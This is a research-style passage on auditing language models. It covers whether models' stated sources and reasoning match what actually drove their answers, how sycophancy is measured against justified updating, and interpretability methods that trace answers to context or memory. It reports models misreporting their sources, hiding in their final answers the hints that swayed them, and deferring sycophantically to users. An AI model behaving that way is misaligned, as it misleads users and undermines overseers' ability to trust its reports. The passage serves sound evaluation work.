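Some psychologists explain human hallucinations as expectations that outweigh the senses. In a 2017 study, Powers and colleagues repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a faint tone, then left out the tone more and more often. According to *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, everyone reported hearing some tones that the experimenters had not played, but people with a history of hallucinations did so much more often. In a statistical model, excessive reliance on prior beliefs accounted for the difference.

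This account has the same difficulty as other attempts to infer weights from responses. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* explains that someone may hear an absent voice because the expectation is too strong or because the brain gives too little weight to silence. The evidence is also mixed about which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes that some studies suggest people prone to hallucinations generally expect to hear speech in noise, rather than being more sensitive to expectations taught in the experiment.

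The analogy works best for the altered images, where a strong expectation competes with visible evidence. It doesn't explain arbitrary revenue figures, which models produce when their prior is weak. A model's description of an absent image doesn't show that the model had anything like a person's experience of hearing a tone. Training that never teaches a model to decline can explain such descriptions.

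### The same reasoning for opposite answers

If a model cites a figure on page 38 of a report, anyone with the report can check it. A model's claim that it answered from memory, or that a particular line of reasoning led to its answer, is harder to check. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested such claims with 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. The paper counts the six models tested as eight because two were run both with and without extended reasoning.

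For the obscure subjects, he compared two conditions. In one, he showed the model the document after it had answered the question. In the other, he prompted the model to use its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata then measured how similar the model's written reasoning was in the two conditions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

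In one case, the document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the description in one condition and rejected it in the other. In its reasoning both times, the model mentioned that Seki was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet and taught guitar, so these facts do little to help an auditor explain why its answers differed.

However, the similarity scores don't show that the models gave the same account of their sources. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed the phrases a model would use to name its source, such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". GPT-4o was also an exception to the general pattern, because its reasoning changed reliably with its answer. In the five pairs he read, GPT-4o stated specific facts when it had already answered the question, but admitted uncertainty when the prompt told it to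 use its own knowledge.

A separate test of source claims used more than 2,200 answers that followed the document. A program searched near the document's answer for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training", and flagged the response if it contained one and didn't also credit the document. Since the documents were wrong, a model was unlikely to have known their answers independently. The program flagged 3.6% of answers from DeepSeek R1, 15.2% from Llama 4 Maverick, and between 4.2% and 6.2% in the other six set-ups.

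Some of the flagged answers contained further inventions. One document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama's answer reported finding a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists.

Jeripity Venkata checked the flags by hand and found that about 40% were wrong, mostly because the model had used such phrases while assessing the document. Correcting for this lowers Llama's rate to about 9%. He calls the original rates upper bounds, but checking the flags can't reveal false claims the program missed.

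The mix of prompts may also have lowered the rates. His reported follow rates suggest that about two-thirds of these answers came from prompts that told the model to use only the document. Little in such a prompt would lead a model to claim independent knowledge, so false claims may be more common when the model has to choose between its sources.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Another way to test a model's account of its reasoning is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question. The auditor asks the question with and without the hint, keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

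Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the earlier low rates don't apply to all reasoning models. Models also disclosed hints designed to elicit sycophancy more often (53.9%) than hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

Users may see much less of this disclosure than researchers do. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' internal reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised in their reasoning. The low rate in final answers fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that most frontier models rarely disclosed a user's influence.

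A keyword search can overstate disclosure because a model may mention a hint without saying that it affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore used a language model as the judge. But Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A written explanation may leave out an influence and still describe other steps accurately. An auditor should therefore distinguish a model that omits the hint from one that misstates the source of its answer by claiming to have worked it out without help.

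Some answers would have changed even without the hint. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 of the 1,000 also switch to it when the auditor repeats the original question. About 20 of the 100 switches then had nothing to do with the hint, so a model that disclosed every real influence would mention the hint in only about 80 of the 100 cases. The auditor should repeat the questions without hints to estimate how many switches are unrelated to the hint.

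### Comparing stated sources with real ones

For the manufacturer, the auditor asks for the revenue and its source with the original report attached, then asks again with the edited report. The closed-book test shows whether the model could have answered from memory. The table shows how the source the model gave for its original answer scores against these results.

| Source the model gives | Answer follows the edit | Answer stays at the remembered figure | Answer varies whatever the report contains |
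|---|---|---|---|
| The report | Correct | False citation | Invented answer, false citation |
| Its own knowledge | False claim of independent knowledge | Correct | Invented answer, false claim of knowledge |
| The report, which agrees with its own knowledge | Correct if the closed-book answer is the same | Wrongly credits the report | Invented answer, false claim about both |
| None | Undisclosed use of the report | Undisclosed use of memory | Undisclosed guess |
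| A guess | Fails to credit the report | Fails to credit memory | Correct |

Overall accuracy can be a misleading summary of these scores. Suppose the edit shows that 140 of a model's 200 answers came from the report and 60 from memory. The model cites the report for 133 of the 140 and 54 of the 60, and credits its own knowledge for the rest. It names the right source for 133 + 6 = 139 answers, or 69.5%, which is slightly below the 70% it would score by citing the report every time.

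The auditor should therefore give separate citation rates for answers from each actual source. This model cites the report for 95% of the answers that came from it and 90% of those that came from memory, so a citation barely helps the user tell them apart. The largest models Abbas and colleagues tested had the same problem.

Asking for a source may change the answer, for example by making the model read the report more carefully. To check, the auditor can run the edit test on some questions without asking for a source. If the model then follows the report less often, the scores apply only to prompts that ask for a source.

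## Detecting sycophancy without penalising justified updating

A user's remark can also be evidence. In the earlier example, the user's casual recollection of $4.7 billion is worth 1 bit, so it should not overturn the model's 2-bit preference for $4.2 billion. But if the user is the manufacturer's finance director, whose word might be worth 6 bits, the model should favour $4.7 billion at odds of 16 to 1.

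A changed answer therefore doesn't prove sycophancy. An auditor who only counts changes will penalise a model for updating on the finance director's claim. To avoid this, the auditor needs to know how much the answer would change if someone else made the same claim, and how much it should change.

### The same opinion from someone else

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the probability of uncertain outcomes, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would accept a certain behaviour. Each question included a piece of evidence and came in three versions. The neutral version contained no opinion. The third-party version said that someone with a common first name believed the outcome would occur, and the user version replaced the name with "I".

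The measure of influence is the change in log-odds from one version to the next. With logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)], in natural logarithms,

third-party shift = logit(p with third party) − logit(p neutral)

user shift = logit(p with user) − logit(p with third party)

The third-party shift estimates how far the model's answer moves in response to an opinion, whoever holds it. The user shift is the additional movement when the opinion is the user's.

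| Model | Third-party shift | User shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |

(The published figures for Llama do not quite add up.)

Haiku's total shift would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. Slightly more than half of that shift also occurred when a stranger held the opinion, so a test that only added the user's view would have made the user's influence look more than twice as large as it was. Llama's total shift would raise 50% to 63%, and all of it depended on the opinion being the user's. GPT-4o mini's total shift was 2.6 times Haiku's, but the part that depended on the opinion being the user's was almost the same size in both models.

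The split between the user shift and the third-party shift is less certain than their total. Haiku's third-party shift was not statistically significant, although its smaller user shift was. When Atwell and colleagues sampled each probability five times instead of once, the two shifts became 0.061 and 0.115, and both were significant.

A stranger is also an imperfect comparison. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, so the third-party shift may already contain some sycophancy. But users may know more than strangers, particularly about their own work, and then part of the user shift is justified. A finance director should therefore be compared with someone equally well informed.

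An auditor should report both shifts, because a developer can shrink one by enlarging the other. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probability estimates, with the same target in all three versions. The user shift fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the third-party shift rose from −0.042 to 0.657, so their sum fell by only about a third. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model giving third parties' opinions nearly as much influence as users' opinions.

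### Error against the model's own probabilities

Comparing sources shows who influences a model, but not whether the influence is too large. Atwell and colleagues therefore also asked each model for its prior probability of the outcome X, and for the probability of the evidence E if X occurs and if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior that these answers imply:

implied posterior = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

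The error is the root-mean-square difference between the implied posterior and the posterior the model states. Calculating it doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

Suppose a model's prior is 40%, and it assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome occurs and 30% if it doesn't. The implied posterior is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If the model reports 50%, it has updated too little. If it then moves to 55% after the user states an opinion, its gap from the implied posterior shrinks from 7 points to 2. The same 5-point shift from 65% to 70% would have widened the gap from 8 points to 13.

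So sycophancy can make a model more accurate by accident. Haiku's error fell by 0.091 (about 9 percentage points) where it had updated too little and rose by 0.032 where it had updated too much. Its overall error hardly changed. With five samples, GPT-4o mini's overall error fell by 0.096, which an auditor could mistake for better reasoning.

The rise in error among models that had updated too much is partly arithmetic. Atwell and colleagues looked at cases in which the stated posterior was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further, which can only increase the error. The fall in error in the other cases is more informative, because a large enough shift could have overshot the implied posterior and increased the error instead.

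The implied posterior also gives no weight to the user's opinion, because it is based only on the evidence E. A model that gives an informed user's opinion some weight may therefore count as less rational. An auditor could fix this by also asking the model for the probability that this user would hold this opinion if the outcome were going to occur, and the probability if it weren't.

### Friends, experts and tools

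Shapira and colleagues compared users with a wider range of sources. They took multiple-choice questions that two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that Llama-3.3-70B found most plausible, to make the error tempting. They attributed the answer to the user, a friend or other layperson, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

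All of these sources led models to give up correct answers, and the credible ones did this much more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when told it had been right 90% of the time than when told 50% or 20%. Some increase is correct, since the formula for sources of known accuracy gives these accuracies Bayes factors of 81, 9 and 2.25 on a question with ten options.

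The lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources, but most models shifted their answers nearly as far when the user reported what the tool had returned. The apparent quality of the evidence therefore mattered more than how it reached the model. In another test, the prompt presented one wrong answer as the user's belief and a different wrong answer as the belief of a more credible source, such as a professor. When models abandoned the correct answer, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user.

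The four models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a layperson the user had spoken to. This agrees with *BASIL*, where the user shift was positive and significant in all six models. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and one measured stated probabilities while the other counted answers. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that users influence models more than neutral third parties do.

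The comparison is weaker evidence about why a model treats a user's answer differently from a friend's. The model might reasonably give the friend's answer less weight because it is second-hand. It might also give the user's answer more weight on the assumption that someone asking a question has thought about it more than a passing acquaintance has.

### Who will see the answer

If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they can't see its answer. But in the audience test described earlier, a user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount whether the user or only an independent grader would see them. In both conditions, Shapira and colleagues told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

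This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers checked in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also gave the models a side task with two options. The first earned points (0.8, for example) only if the user received the response, and the second always earned 0.4. A model that maximises its score should choose differently depending on who will receive the response. In other versions, the second option earned more whoever received the response, which exposed any model that picked the first option whenever the user would receive it.

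The test counts against one version of the approval-seeking account, in which a model works out whom it needs to please and adjusts its answer. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with users, learned in training, that might persist even when the user can't see the answer. The instructions also removed any reward for approval even when the user could see the answer, so the difference between the conditions was smaller than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

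### Resisting users and good sources alike

A model that rarely changes its answer will look free of sycophancy. To see whether models that resisted users also rejected correct suggestions, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the correct answer. These questions made up half of the set. They measured how often each model adopted a suggestion from the user and from a source described as reliable.

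| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it also turned down most suggestions from reliable sources, including correct ones. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 1.4 times as high when the suggestion came from the reliable source as when it came from the user. For Sonnet 5, they were more than ten times as high. Sonnet 5 therefore responded more to the difference in reliability, although it gave users far too much credit. A model can yield to users less often by raising its threshold for accepting suggestions, without getting any better at judging what users say.

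Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, which would have made it harder for anyone to change them. To test for this, the researchers compared each model's behaviour with and without interventions to reduce sycophancy. They added system prompts that warned against deferring to the user, and in two open models they also altered internal activity. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources. The drop in deference to users correlated closely with the drop in deference to reliable sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

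Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer was right, the researchers replied with a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, they supplied a reference note that supported the correct answer. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its errors after reading the note. Introducing the same note with "I think" lowered the correction rate to 53.9%, and the other three models also corrected fewer errors. The models evidently give a user's opinion less weight than a reference note, though they may give it more weight than a stranger's.

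Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also cut useful corrections by 53.7 points. This trade-off is common, but on questions about less well-known people and works, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised useful corrections by 9.6. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept useful corrections improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B.

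The reference notes in this experiment always supported the truth, so a model that accepted every note would get a perfect score for correction. The experiment can therefore detect models that fail to update on accurate notes, but not models that accept whatever a document says.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also looked for a common cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had yielded to a user's unsupported claim, and estimated how much setting a given weight (one of the model's billions of internal numbers) to zero would reduce the probability of the yielding answer. For a weight w, the estimate is −w times the slope of the model's loss with respect to w, where a higher loss means a less probable answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then set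 the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, which was about one in ten million of the model's weights.

On new questions from the same collections, the share of answers that yielded to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Scores for reading, factual knowledge and programming changed little, so general damage probably doesn't explain the drop.

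The researchers chose the weights without using any claims from experts, reference works or tools. Yet removing the weights made both models less responsive to such sources, including when the source was right and the model was wrong. In Llama, the log-odds movement towards a reliable source's correct answer fell by 53%, and movement towards a user's false answer fell by 35%. In Qwen, the drops were 25% and 42% respectively.

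When Shapira and colleagues repeated their search for weights linked to sycophancy using claims from reliable sources instead of users, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. The overlap was 85% and 70% when they repeated the original search with different examples of sycophancy, and about 1% when they based the search on plain factual recall. Sycophancy and useful updating thus appear to rely on some of the same weights, but other weights may respond specifically to users.

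### What training for approval explains

The older explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from training on human preferences. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer, and train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the language model will learn to agree.

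Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, an earlier paper by the same first author, worked out when this happens. In an idealised version of the training, each reply's probability grows in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. For a user with a false belief, the result is

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(βr) of agreeing replies / average e^(βr) of correcting replies)

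If a model agrees 30% of the time before training and the ratio in brackets is 2.7, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.43 to 1.16, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. If replies that correct the user receive more reward than replies that agree, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

To find out whether reward models more often favour agreement or correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

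This kind of training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the user's answer, and so does treating the user's word as stronger evidence than it is. So the answers to these questions alone cannot show whether a model has learned to agree with users or learned that users are usually right.

Wishes provide a better test, because wanting an answer to be true is not evidence that it is. In some of their tests of the two open models, Shapira and colleagues had users say things like "I'd be pleased if you said B". Llama yielded to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as to reworded statements of belief (57.6%). Qwen yielded to wishes 73.6% of the time and to reworded statements of belief 50.6% of the time. These results are hard to explain if the models are only misjudging evidence. When a system prompt asked Llama to avoid being overly agreeable, Llama yielded to wishes only 4.3% of the time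 but still yielded to beliefs 29.5% of the time, which suggests that it can treat the two differently.

Preference training is also a natural explanation for why models give users' claims more weight than those of neutral third parties, and why they praise poor work. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback, which stayed at about 50% in Llama and rose from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Excessive updating better explains why models also defer to experts and tools, why they defer more to sources with higher stated accuracy, and why hiding the answer from the user makes so little difference.

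The two accounts are compatible, since a reward for agreement could have taught models to overvalue users' claims. For factual questions, the evidence favours the view that current models give users' claims too much weight, probably in part because they were trained for approval. The wishes are the main exception. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for the four frontier models in the audience test.

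### Deference in ordinary prose

Most users ask questions in a way that reveals what they think, rather than asking for a probability or an option letter, and the model replies with slightly more or less confidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured this with 349 claims, such as that daily social media use harms adolescents' mental health by a certain amount. For each claim, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash together wrote 32 prompts, ranging in tone from sceptical to convinced. The same models also judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim, by estimating what the writer would pay for a bet that returned $1 if the claim were true.

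For each claim, the researchers fitted a straight line:

logit(support in the reply) = constant + slope × logit(support in the prompt)

The constant captures the model's general opinion of the claim, and the slope measures how much the reply shifts with the user's apparent confidence. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. If a model with a score of 28 rates a claim 50% likely when the user seems undecided, it rates the claim about 65% likely when the user seems 90% sure.

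| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

The scores date from August 2026. The second column covers prompts that set a task and take the claim for granted, such as a request for a health notice with an exaggerated statistic. All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested deferred more on these prompts than in conversation. Going along with a premise can be harmless, as when a student needs talking points for one side of a debate, so the researchers kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered. A model can also do the task without accepting the premise. Asked for the health notice, Claude Fable 5 wrote it with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

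Botas and colleagues tried to exclude justified updating by choosing public questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and by removing prompts that contained new evidence. This approach gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence. That is reasonable for a question about social media research, but it would be wrong for a finance director's view of the company's revenue.

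They also warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could get a low Pander Score. The comparison between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 shows why this matters, so a low score needs a second test in which the user does supply good evidence. The rankings are more dependable than the scores. All the models scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap large enough to move a score from near zero to a level that indicates clear deference.

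### One false belief in nineteen forms

The wording of a belief can change how much it influences a model, even when its content stays the same. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tests 3,462 false facts, each expressed in 19 ways. A prompt might attribute the claim that London is the capital of France to a reference book, the user's brother or a rumour, or it might assume the claim in a question, such as "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?" After each statement, the researchers asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted a model as following the statement only if it said no to Paris and yes to London.

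The measure is one minus the memorisation ratio, so a higher figure means the model follows the context more often. On average across 16 open models, the most persuasive forms included a tone suited to a small child, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority. The least persuasive included tentative statements, questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?" and reports of what someone else believes.

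Some of these differences are justified. An authority's claim is better evidence than one from somebody's brother, and "might be" is a weaker claim than "is". A model that goes along with "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be accepting a hypothetical. But a command or a childish tone adds no evidence, so any extra change it causes in the model's output is a fault. An auditor can use pairs of prompts that differ only in such features to find excess influence without deciding how much the original claim should have influenced the model.

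Larger models and instruction-trained models generally resisted the false beliefs better, but the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 percentage points more often than the base version. Du and colleagues tested only false beliefs, so greater resistance could again mean either better judgement or a tendency to resist beliefs whether or not they are true.

### The paired test

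To tell judgement from stubbornness, the auditor needs both true and false claims, each coming from both a user and a credible source. Shapira and colleagues used this design to evaluate the models they had removed weights from. They used true claims for questions the model had initially got wrong and false claims for questions it had got right. The table gives the average movement in log-odds towards the claimed answer.

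| Model | User, true claim | Reliable source, true claim | User, false claim | Reliable source, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.91 | 6.14 | 5.59 | 6.49 |
| Llama, weights removed | 2.95 | 2.86 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06 | 24.86 | 16.37 | 24.97 |
| Qwen, weights removed | 13.29 | 18.72 | 9.42 | 15.91 |

A stubborn model would have low figures in all four columns, and a gullible one would have high figures in all four. The auditor is looking for a model that moves a little for the user and more for the reliable source, even in the last column. A model that believes a reliable source on the rare occasion when the source is wrong has not made a mistake in weighing evidence.

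By that standard, the original Llama barely distinguished between its sources. It shifted by about 6 units for either one, although a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of only about 3.3 on a question with four options. Removing the weights roughly halved Llama's response to true claims from both sources, but it still barely distinguished between them. Qwen shifted much too far for every source, but it favoured the reliable one both before and after the intervention. The rate of yielding to users fell by about 20 points in both models, which on its own would have suggested that the intervention worked equally well in both.

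For the manufacturer, the auditor would choose some questions where the model's prior favours the correct figure by about 2 bits and others where it favours a wrong figure by the same amount. The priors need to match because a model will change its answer more easily when its prior is weak, regardless of who objects. The auditor then presents the rival figure as the user's recollection and as the finance director's statement. Each claim should come in a new conversation, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to change its answer when its first answer is visible.

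True and false claims from the same source should shift the model's log-odds by about the same amount, because the model can check them only against its prior, which the shift already excludes. If true claims shift the log-odds more, the right answer may have prompted the model to recall supporting facts, which would count in its favour.

A final pair of prompts can separate general credulity from special treatment of users. The auditor states that the user and an outside source have each been right on 90% of similar questions with four options. If wrong answers are equally likely, an answer from either one provides about 4.8 bits of evidence. A model that moves 6 bits toward the source's answer and 7 toward the user's has therefore moved about 1.2 bits too far for the source and 2.2 too far for the user. The 1.2 bits common to both reflect general credulity, and the extra bit reflects special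 treatment of the user, because the two stated track records are the same.

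## Looking for the source of an answer inside the model

When a model's answer changes less than it should after the model reads a report, behavioural tests may not show whether the model read the report poorly or read it well and discounted it. An auditor who can inspect the model's internal activity may be able to tell, because the model can represent a figure from the report internally even when its answer doesn't reflect that figure.

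Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, such as the words of an uploaded report, into a token's stream. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately and appear to store much of what the model learned in training.

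### Scoring attention and feed-forward activity

If attention heads bring in the evidence and feed-forward layers supply the prior, the activity of each should be a clue to where an answer came from. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to detect statements that a retrieved document doesn't support. Given a question, an accurate document and the model's response, it computes two kinds of score for each token of the response.

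The context score is calculated separately for each attention head. It is the cosine similarity between the response token's final-layer residual stream and the average final-layer residual stream of the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most.

The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the next-word probabilities read from the residual stream. A technique called the logit lens gets these probabilities at any layer by applying the model's last step early.

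They then choose the heads and layers whose scores best track errors in hand-labelled responses, and combine them:

error score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

where α and β are positive numbers that they fit by regression. They report accuracy as the chance that a response with an unsupported statement gets a higher error score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A version that compares passages instead of tokens reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.73 for Llama-3-8B on one collection. RAGAS, a tool that examines only the text, reached 0.73, 0.75 and 0.68. That is a modest gain for a method that requires the model's attention weights and residual streams as well as labelled responses.

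The error score also doesn't identify the source of an answer. If the model produces $4.2 billion from memory and the report gives the same figure, the response contains no error to detect. A high knowledge score doesn't mean that the model has the answer in memory, either. The feed-forward layers added less when the model had the right answer stored than when it made one up.

### A direction that switches between context and memory

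Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the point inside a model that determines whether it answers from the context or from prior knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of prompts containing the same false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and the same question. One prompt contained an instruction to ignore the context, and the other an instruction to use only the context. After fine-tuning, the model answered both prompts correctly in 95% of pairs.

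They then copied the output of the attention heads from one run into the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer between Paris and London. London remained improbable inside the model until after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably determine which source to use and the later ones retrieve the answer.

To isolate the switch, they searched for a single direction, u, in the residual stream after layer 16. They replaced the amount of u in one run with the amount from the other, and adjusted u until the first run produced the second run's answer. With u in hand, they could drop the instruction and set the amount themselves:

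new stream = old stream + (c − amount of u in the old stream) × u

Here c is 6 for the context and −6 for memory. If the stream contains 4 units of u, setting c to −6 subtracts 10 units and leaves everything else unchanged.

This produced both correct answers for 83% of pairs. The same direction worked for 73% of pairs in the ordinary Llama model, which had no training on the task. Minder and colleagues also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context than when it had to work the answer out.

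To use this method, an auditor must be able to change a model's activity while it runs. Finding the direction also depends on explicit instructions about which source to use, which users rarely give. An auditor who wants to read the direction during ordinary questions should first check the readings against answers whose source is already known from editing the document. A steered answer may also not last, since new coin tosses largely undid the effect of a steering vector in two of the models discussed earlier.

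*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) controls the same balance using only token probabilities. Its method, CK-PLUG, computes the next word's probabilities with and without the document. Where the document makes the model less certain, it replaces the usual score for each word with

α × log P(word without document) + (1 − α) × log [P(word with document) / P(word without document)]

When we compare two answers, the first logarithm gives the prior and the second gives the evidence, so α and 1 − α act as integration weights on them. Suppose the prior favours $4.2 billion by 2 bits and a report favours $4.7 billion by 5 bits. At α = 0.5 the result is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 bits, half the unweighted −3, which still favours the report's figure. At α = 0.8 it is 1.6 − 1 = +0.6 bits, which favours the remembered figure. In one test with false documents, raising α from 0 to 1 increased Llama-3-8B's memorisation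 ratio from 9.9% to 71.9%.

However, CK-PLUG's trigger can miss a conflict. Suppose a model answering from memory gives $4.2 billion a 60% probability and $4.7 billion a 40% probability, and an edited report raises the probability of $4.7 billion to 95%. The model's uncertainty falls from 0.97 to 0.29 bits, so the method detects no conflict even though the report reversed the answer.

### Attributing an answer to parts of the context

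A long report may contain hundreds of sentences, and the auditor may not know which one to edit. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a statement to the sentences that led the model to produce it:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and record how probable the model's original statement is without them. Repeat this 32 times or more.
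3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences because only two of the sentences mattered much. The auditor needs token probabilities for a supplied response but doesn't need access to the model's internal activity.

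Deleting sentences at random also works when the text repeats a fact. Suppose two sentences give the revenue, and the model assigns $4.2 billion a probability of 97% if it sees either one but only 20% if it sees neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 97%, so both would seem irrelevant. But across all four combinations of keeping or deleting them, each sentence raises the log-odds by an average of 2.4 (in natural logarithms), and the regression divides the effect between them.

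Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effect of new deletions on the responses of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 rounds, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and deleting one sentence at a time. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the context, that instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

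The method cannot delete the model's memory, though, so a sentence scores low if the model had already learned its contents. Trinh and colleagues found the same weakness in other attribution tools.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a successor that saves computation by using the model's attention heads. The method learns how much to rely on each head when predicting the effects of deletions. Training took about 64,000 runs of the model, but attributing a new statement then took less than half the time of a single run. The results were about as good as those from repeated deletion, while a plain average over all heads did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. The method also worked on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where it traced answers to sentences in the model's written reasoning. Because it learns from deletions, it has the same difficulty with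 facts the model already learned in training.

### Heads that change roles

Some researchers have tried to label individual attention heads by whether they draw on the model's memory or on the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in GPT-2 XL. In one experiment, the context contained both the remembered answer and a false one. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the context instead of retrieving it from memory. An answer that matches the model's memory may therefore have come from the context.

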